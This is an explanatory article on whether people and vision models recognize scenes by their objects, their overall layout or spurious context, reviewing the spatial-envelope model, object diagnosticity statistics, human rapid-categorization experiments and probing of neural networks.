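# Do vision models recognize scenes by objects, layout or spurious context?

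## What scene recognition is and how researchers find the cues behind it

Scene recognition is the task of telling what kind of place an image shows, such as a kitchen, a beach or a highway. People do it at a glance. Computer-vision researchers have worked on it for decades. *Deep Learning for Scene Classification* (Zeng, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes the form they usually study, in which a program assigns each image to one category from a fixed list. A correct answer from a person or a program does not show which information in the image produced it.

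A photograph of a kitchen might show a stove in a narrow, enclosed room with counters down both sides, and an estate agent's watermark in the corner. One viewer might recognize the kitchen by the stove, and another by the shape of the room, without naming anything in it. A model trained on property listings could rely on the watermark alone if that agent had supplied most of the kitchen photographs. On a test made from the same listings, all three would answer "kitchen" and score the same.

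### Categories, cues and shortcuts

A cue is any information in an image that a person or model can use to reach an answer. In scene recognition, the answer is a scene category, or the kind of place shown. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues singled out a basic level of category, which *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* describes as the most abstract level at which things still share a common shape. "Kitchen" is a basic-level category, while "indoor" is superordinate, meaning more general. A cue that is good enough to identify "indoor" can be useless for identifying "kitchen", so it matters which level an experiment tested.

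Global scene properties describe the whole view, and a viewer can estimate them without identifying any object. The usual examples are openness, average depth and ease of moving through the space. Simple image statistics carry some of this information. Anderson, Elder and colleagues (2022) note in *The time-course of real-world scene perception* that open views such as beaches contain relatively more strong horizontal edges, and closed ones such as forests more vertical edges. Layout is a related term for the arrangement of surfaces and objects in space, regardless of what the objects are, so a kitchen and a laundry room can have nearly the same layout.

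A diagnostic object is one whose presence tells the viewer which category the image belongs to. Two quantities help to pick such objects out, and Wiesmann and Võ (2023), in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, compute both from databases of labelled photographs:

$$\text{frequency} = P(\text{object} \mid \text{scene}), \qquad \text{specificity} = P(\text{scene} \mid \text{object}).$$

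Suppose a collection of 1,000 indoor photographs includes 100 kitchens. Chairs appear in 80 of the kitchens and in 600 photographs overall, while stoves appear in 70 of the kitchens and in 75 photographs overall. Chairs have the higher frequency in kitchens (0.80 against 0.70), but their specificity is only 80/600, or about 0.13, against 70/75, or about 0.93, for stoves. A photograph with a chair is therefore only slightly more likely to show a kitchen than one picked at random from the collection (0.13 against 0.10).

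Context is everything in the image other than the thing to be named. An object is congruent with a scene if people usually find it there and incongruent if they do not, like a fire hydrant in a kitchen. The watermark is a spurious cue, which means it accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in all the conditions where the model will be used. A decision rule that relies on such a cue is a shortcut, and it fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer.

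In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show why shortcuts are hard to notice. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that kept this pattern but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended cue, and no test drawn from the same source could have revealed that the network was using position instead.

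### Recognizing a place and recognizing a thing in it

People often confuse scene recognition with object recognition, but the surroundings play a different role in each. The walls, counters and stove in the kitchen photograph are part of what a model must recognize to name the place, but they are context when the task is to identify the toaster on the counter. A finding that a model "uses the background" can therefore be a criticism in object recognition, whereas in scene recognition it can mean that the model is doing the task well.

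The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with birds. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue when the task is to sort waterbirds from landbirds by the birds' characteristics, but when the task is to sort the pictures by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird is the spurious cue.

The standard datasets divide roughly along this line. SUN (Scene UNderstanding) and Places consist of photographs labelled by place. The SUN team drew about 900 scene categories from dictionary words that could complete phrases such as "I am in a place". The commonly used subset, SUN397, has 108,754 images in 397 categories. Places took over SUN's category list. In *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) searched for each category name together with adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny", downloaded tens of millions of images, and paid workers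 to accept or reject them, which left 10,624,928 images in 434 categories. A subset with 365 categories, Places365, is often used to train scene networks.

ImageNet is mostly about objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images for 21,841 concepts by 2014. When researchers say a model was trained on ImageNet, they usually mean a subset of 1,000 classes with one label per image. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog breeds among these classes and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). A few of the classes are places, such as lakesides and valleys. The word "elevator" names an object in ImageNet, whereas Places has separate classes for an elevator's door, interior and lobby.

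The challenge's organizers recognized early that a program might label an object correctly by relying on context. In 2011 they added a task in which the program also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned what the object itself looked like. They dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach" because nobody could sensibly draw a box around them.

The labels in a network's training data affect which tasks the network is good at. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of AlexNet, an early network since replaced by newer designs, on Places365 and another on ImageNet. They then fitted the same simple classifier to the features of each. The Places copy scored higher than the ImageNet copy on SUN397 (56.1% against 42.6%) but lower on Caltech256, a set of object photographs (46.5% against 67.0%).

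A single label per image is a rough measure of scene recognition. In Places, one photograph of people camping in a junkyard is labeled "junkyard", so a network that answered "campsite" was marked wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images in ImageNet, which thousands of papers have used, show objects from several of its classes. They also found that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training images. A model could do well on that class by learning to recognize that building, a spurious cue like the estate agent's watermark.

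### From pixels to a label

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies small filters to every part of the image. The first filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses into patterns covering larger areas, up to parts of objects and rooms. The network then merges the local responses into one description of the whole image, often by averaging them or taking their maximum across positions. A final layer converts this description into a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. Averaging discards much of the information about where things were, which is one reason to think such a network may not need to use layout.

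A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text. Some VLMs score an image against candidate phrases such as "a photo of a kitchen" and return the best match. Others write answers to questions. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) describes how this second kind works. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a projection step converts these into "visual tokens" in the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the question. In most current designs, the visual tokens come before the question and cannot draw on anything after them, so they hold the same information whatever the user asks. Any selection of what matters has to happen later.

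### Brief glances and forced choices

The oldest way to study scene recognition in people is to limit how much they see. *Actions at a glance* (Reger, Vrabie and colleagues, 2025) used a typical sequence. A cross appeared for one second to fix the participants' gaze, followed by a photograph for between 33 and 500 milliseconds, and then a mask made of tiny, jumbled tiles from the same photograph. The mask interferes with what remains of the image in the visual system, so viewers cannot keep extracting information from it. The participants then typed what they had seen.

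*How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* points out that the interval before the mask measures how long the visual system needs to take information in. The processing that follows may take much longer, so a result like "people recognize scenes in 50 milliseconds" does not necessarily mean that recognition is complete within that time.

How people are asked to respond also affects the results. Reger and colleagues found that half the descriptions were correct at 84 milliseconds for scenes, compared with 68 for objects and 61 for actions. In older work that Anderson and colleagues review, Greene and Oliva found that viewers needed only 50 milliseconds to reach 75% accuracy on scene categories. The two figures are compatible because producing a description from scratch is harder than distinguishing between categories the experimenter has named.

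Most studies use forced choice, where participants must pick from a list and guess if necessary, so their scores have to be compared with chance. Wiesmann and Võ had people choose first between indoor and outdoor and then among eight categories, which puts chance at 1/2 × 1/8, or 6.25%. Anderson and colleagues offered six categories in one task and four in another, which would have made raw percentages hard to compare. They therefore converted scores to a measure called *d′*, which is zero at chance however many options there are. Their participants scored above zero after 13 milliseconds.

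A weakness of forced-choice tests is that the cues a person needs depend on the answers on offer. A glimpse of a tap is enough to choose "kitchen" over "beach" or "highway", but not over "bathroom". Wiesmann and Võ found signs of this in their data, where object statistics computed over only the 16 categories on offer predicted people's answers better than statistics computed over a full database of about 800 categories.

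### Sufficient, necessary, in conflict

A sufficiency test presents one cue alone to see whether people can recognize the scene from it. Wiesmann and Võ cut a single object out of each of 240 photographs, pasted it on plain grey and asked people to choose the scene category. One object was enough for many of the scenes. People chose correctly 73.3% of the time after viewing the object for one second and 52.6% after 50 milliseconds, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing.

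That does not make the object necessary. A necessity test removes the cue and checks whether recognition suffers. If the stove is erased from the kitchen photograph, the counters and the shape of the room are still there, perhaps a fridge too, and most people would still answer "kitchen". The psychologist Alinda Friedman, whom Wiesmann and Võ quote, proposed that certain objects should be "sufficient, but not necessary" in this way. Suppose a viewer answers "kitchen" if there is a stove or a fridge. Either object alone is enough, so neither is necessary. If the viewer instead needs both a table and a small enclosed room before answering "kitchen", each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

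Removal tests can miss a cue when either of two cues is enough for the model to recognize a scene. Removing the stove from a kitchen image may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model was relying on the stove, because it can use the second cue instead. Sufficiency tests can overstate a cue's importance, since a cue that works alone on a grey background may have little effect when the whole room is visible.

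Cue-conflict tests compare the influence of different cues by using images in which they suggest different answers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Standard networks of that time classified this image as an elephant, relying on texture where people rely on shape. A kitchen equivalent would be a stove in a room with the layout of a corridor. Such images show which cue has more influence when the two conflict, but the other may still contribute in ordinary pictures, where they agree.

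### Present in the network, absent from the decision

Researchers can also test necessity by changing the network instead of the image. In ablation, they switch off part of the network to see which answers depend on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) presents a variant for language models. This method deletes one kind of information, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal representation and measures how much its predictions change.

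They were reacting to a more popular method, the probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect some property from a network's internal activity. Suppose a probe can tell from a scene network's middle layers whether a photograph contains a stove. This doesn't show that the network recognizes kitchens by their stoves, because the later layers might use only the signals about room shape. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing as one way a probe can detect something the later layers don't use.

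*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units. The first holds *i + j*, the second *i + j + k* and the third *k*. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers *i + j* perfectly, but changing that unit's value does not affect the output.

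The same thing happens in trained vision networks. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, after training it to count black shapes. They copied the network's internal activity for a patch from one image into its processing of another and checked whether the count changed. In the last layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the object patches, yet swapping them did change the answer, so a network can use a cue even where a probe fails to find it. The shapes were artificial and the task was narrow, but one clear case is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe finds in it.

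It is harder to measure how often models encode visual evidence without using it in practice. Veikherman and colleagues studied errors by two VLMs, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They estimate that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the visual tokens contained evidence for the right answer but the model didn't use it. Because their probe is imperfect, they also give conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The questions were not about scenes, so these percentages should not be generalized to scene recognition.

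Something similar may hold for brains. Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, scanned people viewing 60 scenes and could identify the scene category from activity in early visual cortex, an object-selective region and the parahippocampal place area, which responds more to scenes than to objects. Other participants were faster to categorize scenes that had a clearer category signal in the first two regions, but the study found no such link for the place area. These correlations are weaker evidence than a swap or an ablation, and a missing correlation does not prove that the brain makes no use of the region.

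## The view that people recognize scenes from their overall layout

Some psychologists proposed that viewers can recognize a place from its overall layout, without identifying the objects in it. Researchers traditionally thought that viewers recognize a scene from its objects, for example by identifying a stove, a sink and a fridge and concluding that the place is a kitchen. Anderson and colleagues describe an influential version of the layout view called space-centered theory. According to this theory, the visual system first computes simple statistics over the whole image, uses them to estimate properties of the space, such as openness or mean depth, and then infers the scene category from those properties.

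### Recognition at a glance

The first argument for this view is that people recognize scenes quickly. In the 1970s, the psychologist Mary Potter showed people rapid streams of photographs. *Building the Gist of a Scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2006) reports that they could identify the category of each picture and a few of its objects as it went by. *Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes* reviews similar work in which viewers who knew in advance which picture to look for could detect it when each image lasted only 113 milliseconds.

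Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva began their 1994 paper, *From Blobs to Boundary Edges*, by observing that people identify a scene as fast as a single isolated object, although a scene contains many objects, some of them shadowed or partly hidden. If viewers had to identify the objects first, scenes should take longer. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because one diagnostic object might be enough to identify a scene, and Potter's viewers did notice some objects.

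Schyns and Oliva proposed that viewers start with a blurry version of the scene. To test this, they separated images into spatial frequencies, which measure how often light and dark alternate across the picture. Low frequencies carry large, soft-edged blobs, and high frequencies carry fine edges. They made hybrid images by adding the low frequencies of one scene (up to 8 cycles per image) to the high frequencies of another (above 24), so that one picture contained both a blurry street and a sharply outlined beach. When the hybrid appeared for 30 milliseconds before a mask, people categorized it as the street. At 150 milliseconds they categorized it as the beach. They did not notice that the picture had two interpretations. Schyns and Oliva concluded that viewers make a quick first guess from the coarse blobs, then use the fine edges to refine or overturn it.

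Oliva and Torralba showed that a scene's layout can determine what people take the objects in it to be. When they blurred a picture to 8 cycles per image, viewers confidently described a street with cars, buildings and sky, but the "buildings" were furniture from an indoor photograph.

Colour helps people recognize scenes when detail is missing. Oliva and Torralba report that people recognize a colour image at a resolution of 4 cycles per image about as well as a grey one at 8. They also describe a patient who could not recognize objects by their shape but could still identify scenes from colour and texture.

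### From image energy to a scene category

These findings did not show what a viewer could compute from an image without finding its objects. In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, Oliva and Torralba (2001) answered this question with a working program. They called the program's description of a scene the "spatial envelope", by analogy with the surfaces, such as walls and ground, that enclose a space in architecture.

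Oliva and Torralba settled on five properties: naturalness, openness, roughness, expansion and ruggedness. To choose them, they asked 17 people to sort 81 photographs into groups by overall appearance, ignoring objects and scene categories. At some stage of the sorting, 83% of the participants used openness and 77% used naturalness.

The program begins with a greyscale photograph of 256 × 256 pixels. A Fourier transform expresses it as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spatial frequency and orientation. The squared strength of a pattern is its energy, $A(f_x, f_y)^2$, where $f_x$ and $f_y$ are its horizontal and vertical frequencies. Photographs of man-made places have their energy concentrated at horizontal and vertical edges, while those of natural landscapes have it spread over more orientations. Finely textured scenes have more of their energy at high frequencies than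 scenes with large, smooth surfaces do.

The energy of the whole image doesn't show where the edges are. To capture their rough positions, Oliva and Torralba repeated the calculation in overlapping windows, each 64 pixels across, at the points of an 8 × 8 grid. In each window they measured energy in 5 frequency bands and 12 orientations, which gives 60 numbers per window and 64 × 60 = 3,840 per image. Principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with a smaller set of combinations, reduced these to fewer than 50 features. They used 30 for most properties.

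Each property is then a weighted sum of the features, up to a constant:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the value of feature *i* in the photograph, $d_i$ is the weight the program learned for that feature, and $N$ is the number of features. To train the program to estimate openness, Oliva and Torralba ordered 500 photographs from open to enclosed. The program found the weights that minimized the mean squared error between its estimates and the photographs' positions in that order. In natural scenes, horizontal edges near the middle of the picture, where a horizon would be, raised the estimate of openness, while fine texture at the top, as in a forest, lowered it. Naturalness is closer to either-or, so Oliva and Torralba trained the program to estimate it using 2,000 photographs divided into natural and man-made.

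They tested the estimates by having the program divide new photographs into two groups for each property, such as open and closed:

| Property | What it describes | Scenes | Accuracy from whole-image energy | Accuracy with the 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Undulating, textured forms as against straight horizontal and vertical lines | All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Openness | A visible horizon and few enclosing surfaces | Natural | 93% | 96.5% |
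| Openness | As above | Man-made | 94% | 96% |
| Roughness | The size of the scene's elements, from fine texture to large surfaces | Natural | 92% | 94% |
| Roughness | As above | Man-made | 91% | 92% |
| Expansion | Parallel lines converging into the distance, as on a long street | Man-made | 90% | 94% |
| Ruggedness | Ground that departs from a flat horizontal | Natural | 89% | 91% |

The program also ranked photographs much as people did. With the grid, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.84 for natural scenes and 0.87 for urban ones, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 between people.

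To name a scene, the program first decides whether it is natural or man-made. It then computes three more values: openness, roughness, and either ruggedness (for natural scenes) or expansion (for man-made ones). The difference between two photographs *i* and *j* is the squared distance between their values, after scaling each property to the same spread:

$$D^2(i,j) = (s^i_{\text{open}} - s^j_{\text{open}})^2 + (s^i_{\text{rugg/exp}} - s^j_{\text{rugg/exp}})^2 + (s^i_{\text{rough}} - s^j_{\text{rough}})^2$$

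Suppose a new photograph has the values (1.2, 0.6, −0.3), one labelled "highway" has (1.4, 0.9, −0.5) and one labelled "skyscraper" has (−1.3, −0.8, 0.4). The squared distance from the new photograph is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.17 to the highway and 6.25 + 1.96 + 0.49 = 8.70 to the skyscraper. The program finds the labelled photographs with the smallest distances and gives the new one their most common category.

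The method was right 89% of the time on eight outdoor categories (coasts, countryside, forests, mountains, highways, streets, tall buildings and close-up city views), and 86% of the time without the grid. The test was easier than an eight-way choice because the reported errors are only among the four natural categories or among the four man-made ones, so guessing would have scored 25%. Oliva and Torralba also used typical examples on which at least three of four observers had agreed. Still, three numbers and a natural-or-man-made decision were enough to sort most of these photographs without identifying any objects.

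Later researchers often call the underlying grid of energies GIST. Its success shows that an image contains enough information about layout to separate some categories, but not that people use that information. Probes on neural networks have the same limitation.

### Which scenes people confuse

Viewers' mistakes can show what they use to recognize scenes. If they recognize a desert partly because it is open and hot, they should mistake other open, hot places for deserts. In *Recognition of natural scenes from global properties*, Greene and Oliva (2009) found that when people categorized scenes rapidly, resemblance in global properties, such as openness and temperature, strongly predicted both which scenes they wrongly accepted and how long they took to respond.

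*Natural Scene Categorization from Conjunctions of Ecological Global Properties*, a manuscript from the same line of work, describes such an experiment in detail. Greene and Oliva had 55 people rank 200 photographs of natural landscapes on seven properties. Three described the space (openness, expansion and mean depth). The others were temperature, movement, how easily a person could walk through the place, and how well a person could hide there. The photographs came from eight categories: deserts, fields, forests, lakes, mountains, oceans, rivers and waterfalls.

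In the main experiment, 32 people saw each picture for 30 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and answered whether it belonged to a named category. In each block, half the pictures belonged to the category, and the other half were all high or all low in one property. For example, a person looking for forests might have to reject pictures that all showed a lot of movement. Eight categories, seven properties and two levels (high and low) made 112 conditions. People wrongly answered yes more often when the other pictures shared a property typical of the target category. The correlation between the predicted and actual pattern of these false alarms was 0.47.

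Greene and Oliva then built a model that used only the seven rankings. For each category, it learned the mean and variance of every property, and it assigned a new picture to the category that made the picture's rankings most probable. Its success rates correlated with people's at 0.90. When it mislabelled a picture, people made the same mistake in 69% of cases, against 12.5% expected by chance. In the 2009 paper, a classifier that used only global properties was indistinguishable from people in accuracy and false alarms. Two models that used the objects in the scenes matched the human pattern less well.

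These results are the best evidence that global properties influence how people, and not just programs, recognize scenes. But the model's inputs were rankings that people made with unlimited time and a clear view of the picture. Somebody who has recognized a desert will rank it as hot, so the rankings may already contain the category that the model is supposed to infer from them. The choice of scenes also favoured the layout view, since a field or an ocean has few distinct objects to recognize.

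### Textures that nobody can name

Brady, Shafer-Skelton and Alvarez (2017), in *Global Ensemble Texture Representations are Critical to Rapid Scene Perception*, manipulated images instead of relying on human ratings. They divided each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and measured the energy in each cell at four spatial frequencies and six orientations, for a total of 864 values. They then adjusted random noise until it had nearly the same values. The resulting images kept the scene's texture and rough layout but lost nearly everything else. When 30 people tried to name the places the textures came from, graders accepted only 3.4% of the answers, which was no better than when the experimenters shuffled the answers among the images.

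The experiment tested whether a texture made from a scene could still help people recognize an object that belonged in that scene. A hundred participants saw a texture for half a second, then an object for 100 milliseconds, and typed the object's name. They named 79.4% of objects correctly when the texture came from a scene where the object belonged, and 76.5% when it didn't. Another group, who saw intact photographs instead of textures, scored 82.4% and 72.7%. The 2.9-point difference with textures was about 30% of the 9.7-point difference with photographs.

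The same treatment eliminated the benefit when the first image was an object. Seeing an intact related object first, such as a basketball hoop before a basketball player, raised naming accuracy from 73.7% to 82.9%. With textures made from those objects, 150 participants scored 77.2% whether or not the object was related. Global texture thus provides useful information about scenes that it does not provide about objects.

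In a separate experiment on individual differences, fifty participants watched for changes in a grid of small striped patches. Sometimes the patches rotated and changed the overall pattern, for instance from vertical stripes at the top and horizontal ones at the bottom to the reverse. At other times they rotated just as much but left the pattern intact. The more a change in the overall pattern helped participants notice the rotation, the more a congruent background tended to help them name objects (r = 0.46). Skill at judging the average orientation of four patches, which does not depend on the patches' positions, was not significantly correlated with the background benefit (r = −0.14). The first correlation fell to 0.28 when Brady and colleagues calculated both benefits by subtraction, so its size is uncertain.

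It is also unclear what the textures activated. Nobody could reliably name the scenes, so viewers did not recognize them in the ordinary sense. Brady and colleagues accept that viewers may have perceived the layout and expected the objects that go with it, or that large uniform areas may simply have led them to expect a large object. They do not claim that texture is the only information people use.

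### Rooms with the same shape

Oliva and Torralba developed the spatial envelope on outdoor scenes, where layouts vary a great deal. A beach, for example, is much more open than a forest. The most obvious difficulty for the layout view is that kitchens, offices and bedrooms have similar layouts, since all are small enclosed spaces full of horizontal and vertical edges.

In Oliva and Torralba's own tests, whole-image energy separated indoor from outdoor photographs with 82% accuracy, but most of that came from natural scenes, which are all outdoors. Accuracy on man-made places alone was 75%. The grid and a more flexible classifier raised overall accuracy to 85% and accuracy on man-made places to 82%. Oliva and Torralba considered anything under 90% unsatisfactory, because people find the distinction unambiguous. "Indoor" is also a broad category, and telling a kitchen from a bathroom by layout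 should be even harder.

People have some of the same trouble when they see a scene only briefly. In Walker's experiments, viewers were nearly perfect after 150 milliseconds, but at 30 milliseconds they made more errors on man-made scenes than on natural ones and confused indoor scenes the most. A texture-based classifier made similar errors, which suggests that texture contributes to these judgements. But the classifier did worse than people overall, so people must also have used something else, even at 30 milliseconds.

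*Category systems for real-world scenes* collected human ratings of openness, mean depth and perspective for 720 images. A classifier that used only these ratings identified the type of three-dimensional structure 67.73% of the time, but the semantic category (the kind of place) only 45.76% of the time.

Defenders of the layout view have two replies. The first is that the early program ignored colour, which is also a property of the whole image. Oliva and Torralba cite work in which adding colour raised the accuracy of indoor-outdoor classification above 90%. Colour is less promising for telling one room from another. In the experiments they review, colour sped up the naming of forests, coasts and canyons, which have typical colours, more than the naming of indoor and urban scenes, whose colours vary. The second reply is that layout was never meant to explain scene recognition by itself.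 In their 2006 paper, Oliva and Torralba present it as a fast pathway that runs alongside the analysis of objects and narrows down what those objects could be. This position is easier to defend, but those who hold it can no longer claim that layout alone explains how people recognize a kitchen.

### Coarse before fine?

Oliva and Schyns soon found that viewers do not process coarse and fine information in a fixed order, although the earlier hybrid images had seemed to show that coarse information comes first. A hybrid shown for 30 milliseconds made it easier to recognize a following scene that matched either its coarse or its fine component, so the visual system had registered both. People relied on one or the other depending on the task.

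More recent experiments used random sampling instead of two fixed bands. People watched clips lasting a third of a second, in which random spatial frequencies of a scene appeared at random moments. The experimenters then calculated which frequencies were associated with correct answers at each moment. For indoor categories such as kitchens and offices, the most useful frequencies rose from 20 cycles per image at 42 milliseconds to 33 at 200 milliseconds. For outdoor categories, they fell from 21 at 42 milliseconds to 3 at 267. When people only had to choose between indoor and outdoor, the most useful frequencies rose from 12 to 22, then fell to 10.

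The difference between indoor and outdoor categories at particular moments was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that people process the two in opposite orders. But there was no sign of a universal progression from coarse to fine. Averaged over time, frequencies between 23 and 38 cycles per image mattered more for indoor categories than for outdoor ones, as one would expect if people tell rooms apart by smaller details, possibly including objects.

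This evidence counts against a fixed coarse-to-fine sequence more than against the layout view. Oliva and Torralba point out that "global" does not mean "low frequency". A description of the whole image can include fine edges as long as it records their positions only roughly. The striped patches that Brady and colleagues used are an extreme case. They form an overall pattern, but removing the high frequencies would blur them into uniform grey.

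Researchers also disagree about whether people perceive a scene's global properties before its category. Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, measured how long an image had to be visible for people to answer correctly 75% of the time. The thresholds ranged from 19 to 67 milliseconds, and global properties needed less exposure than basic-level categories. This suggests that, for a moment, a viewer can tell that a place is open but not that it is a lake. *The Time Course of Natural Scene Processing Revisited* objects that a shorter exposure does not prove that the brain finishes processing a property sooner or with less effort.

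The order is also unclear from recordings of electrical activity on the scalp. In *Spatiotemporal cortical dynamics for visual scene processing as revealed by EEG decoding*, signals from about 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared helped a classifier identify the scene's category and openness. For naturalness and roughness, the useful signals came at about 92 milliseconds. If viewers had to estimate all the global properties before inferring the category, one might expect the category signal to come last. But the brain may not use the signals a classifier picks up, so the timing is only weak evidence against the theory.

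### What people use when only texture is left

The most direct challenge to the layout view comes from an experiment designed to favour it. In *The effect of stimulus resolution and object content on human scene categorization*, Wiesmann, Oftring and Võ (2024) asked people to assign scene textures to one of 16 categories. They varied the size of the image areas from which they extracted global information. People beat chance on outdoor scenes with the image divided into a 5 × 5 grid, but needed a 10 × 10 grid for indoor scenes.

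A difference in task may explain why this seems to conflict with Brady and colleagues' finding that people could not name textures made from a 6 × 6 grid. Brady and colleagues asked people to describe the textures in their own words, which is harder than choosing from a list.

Wiesmann and colleagues then examined why some textures were easier than others. They compared people's accuracy with the performance of a classifier trained on global scene properties, and with measures of the objects in the original photographs. The number of objects and their average size predicted human accuracy best. People did well on categories with a few large objects, such as mountains, and badly on those with many small ones, such as restaurants. Wiesmann and colleagues conclude that people seem to use object information even when the experiment encourages them to use global properties.

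A defender of the layout view could interpret the same result differently. Roughness, one of the five spatial envelope properties, depends largely on the size of the elements in a scene. A mountain also survives conversion to texture better than a table of glasses and plates does, because its outline spans many grid cells. People might therefore do better on scenes with a few large objects because more of the layout remains, even if they don't recognize any objects. The analysis was exploratory, and counting the objects in the original photograph doesn't show whether anyone recognized them in the texture. Even so, global properties predicted people's accuracy less well than object measures did, in conditions that should have favored the layout view. Experiments that set an object against a conflicting texture test the two explanations more directly.

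## The view that people recognize scenes from their objects

Someone who sees a stove can infer that the room is probably a kitchen and that there should be a sink nearby. The object view holds that people recognize scenes through such inferences. People store general knowledge about each kind of place, including which objects belong there and where they usually are. Psychologists call this knowledge a frame or schema. On the object view, identifying one suitable object activates the frame, which then supplies the scene category and expectations about whatever the viewer has not yet looked at.

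Friedman proposed this account in 1979. She thought that only "obligatory" objects, which are very likely to occur in the scene and have a strong thematic link to it, could activate a frame. According to Henderson's *Object Identification in Context* (1992), she believed that the viewer then checks for the objects the frame predicts by matching their features, which takes no mental effort, and saves effortful analysis for other objects.

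Another psychologist, Irving Biederman, agreed in 1981 that a viewer can infer from an object "the kind of company it keeps", but he described this as only one of three routes to a schema. A viewer could also start from features of the whole scene that belong to no single object, or from a few related objects and their arrangement. Henderson cites him as a source for the rival view that scene-level features come first. The strict claim that one object is enough is therefore closer to Friedman's position than to Biederman's.

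The object view can explain how people tell a kitchen from an office of the same shape, which the layout view has trouble explaining. Kitchens usually contain a stove, and offices do not. But any given object may be missing from a scene. Henderson compares scenes with words: CAT without the C is a different word, whereas a kitchen without a refrigerator is still recognizably a kitchen. An account based on objects therefore has to specify how strongly each object indicates each kind of place.

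### Which objects are diagnostic

Take 100 photographs each of kitchens, offices and living rooms. Stoves appear in 80 of the kitchens and nowhere else. Chairs appear in 70 of the kitchens, 95 of the offices and 90 of the living rooms. For the category "kitchen", the two measures come out as follows:

| Object | Frequency, P(object \| kitchen) | Specificity, P(kitchen \| object) |
|---|---|---|
| Stove | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/80 = 1.00 |
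| Chair | 70/100 = 0.70 | 70/(70 + 95 + 90) ≈ 0.27 |

The stove and the chair have similar frequencies, but the stove is the diagnostic object because its specificity is much higher. A viewer who sees a stove can answer "kitchen" with certainty. Seeing a chair slightly lowers the probability of a kitchen, from 0.33 to 0.27.

An object with high specificity is not much use if its frequency is low. A rice cooker that appears in four of the kitchens and in no other room has a specificity of 1.00, but it cannot help anyone recognize the other 96 kitchens. Specificity also depends on which other places are in the collection. Adding 100 restaurants, all with chairs, would lower the chair's specificity for kitchens to 70/355, or about 0.20.

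Neither measure covers what a viewer can learn from an object's absence. Of the 45 rooms without a chair, 30 are kitchens, so a missing chair raises the probability of a kitchen to 0.67. Mutual information takes account of both presence and absence:

$$I(S;O) = H(S) - H(S \mid O)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the scene is a kitchen, and $H(S \mid O)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the viewer learns whether the object is there. If one room in three is a kitchen, the uncertainty starts at 0.92 bits. Checking for a stove removes 0.60 bits, while checking for a chair removes only 0.06.

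### What labelled photographs contain

Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, measured these quantities in real photographs. She and three other people outlined and named 48,167 objects in 3,499 images from 16 scene categories, half of them indoor. Anything with a name counted as an object, including "sky" and "wall". After she had merged misspellings and synonyms, 617 names remained. A few of them show how widely the two measures vary:

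| Object | Scene category | Frequency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Bedroom | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stove | Kitchen | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Monitor | Office | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Sofa | Living room | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Car | Street | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Mountain | Mountain | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The object view works better for rooms than for landscapes. Every photograph in the "mountain" category contained a mountain, but many photographs of coasts and open country did too, so identifying a mountain is not enough to determine the type of scene.

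Greene then trained a simple classifier to name the scene category from the labels alone. She trained it on all the photographs but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph. Random guessing would have been right 6.25% of the time.

The first version of the classifier received no object names, only six numbers: how many objects the picture contained, how many different kinds there were, the objects' average size, how much their sizes varied, their centre of mass, and how regular their spacing was. It reached 61% accuracy. Even the object count alone is informative, since kitchens had 33.1 labelled objects on average and mountain scenes 5.1. But the classifier got only 6% of offices right and mistook most of the rest for living rooms.

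A second version received the name and count of every kind of object in each photograph and reached 92% accuracy. Using only the 64 most informative objects gave the same accuracy as using all 617. With only the six most informative, accuracy was 51.4%, somewhat lower than with the six statistics that didn't use object names.

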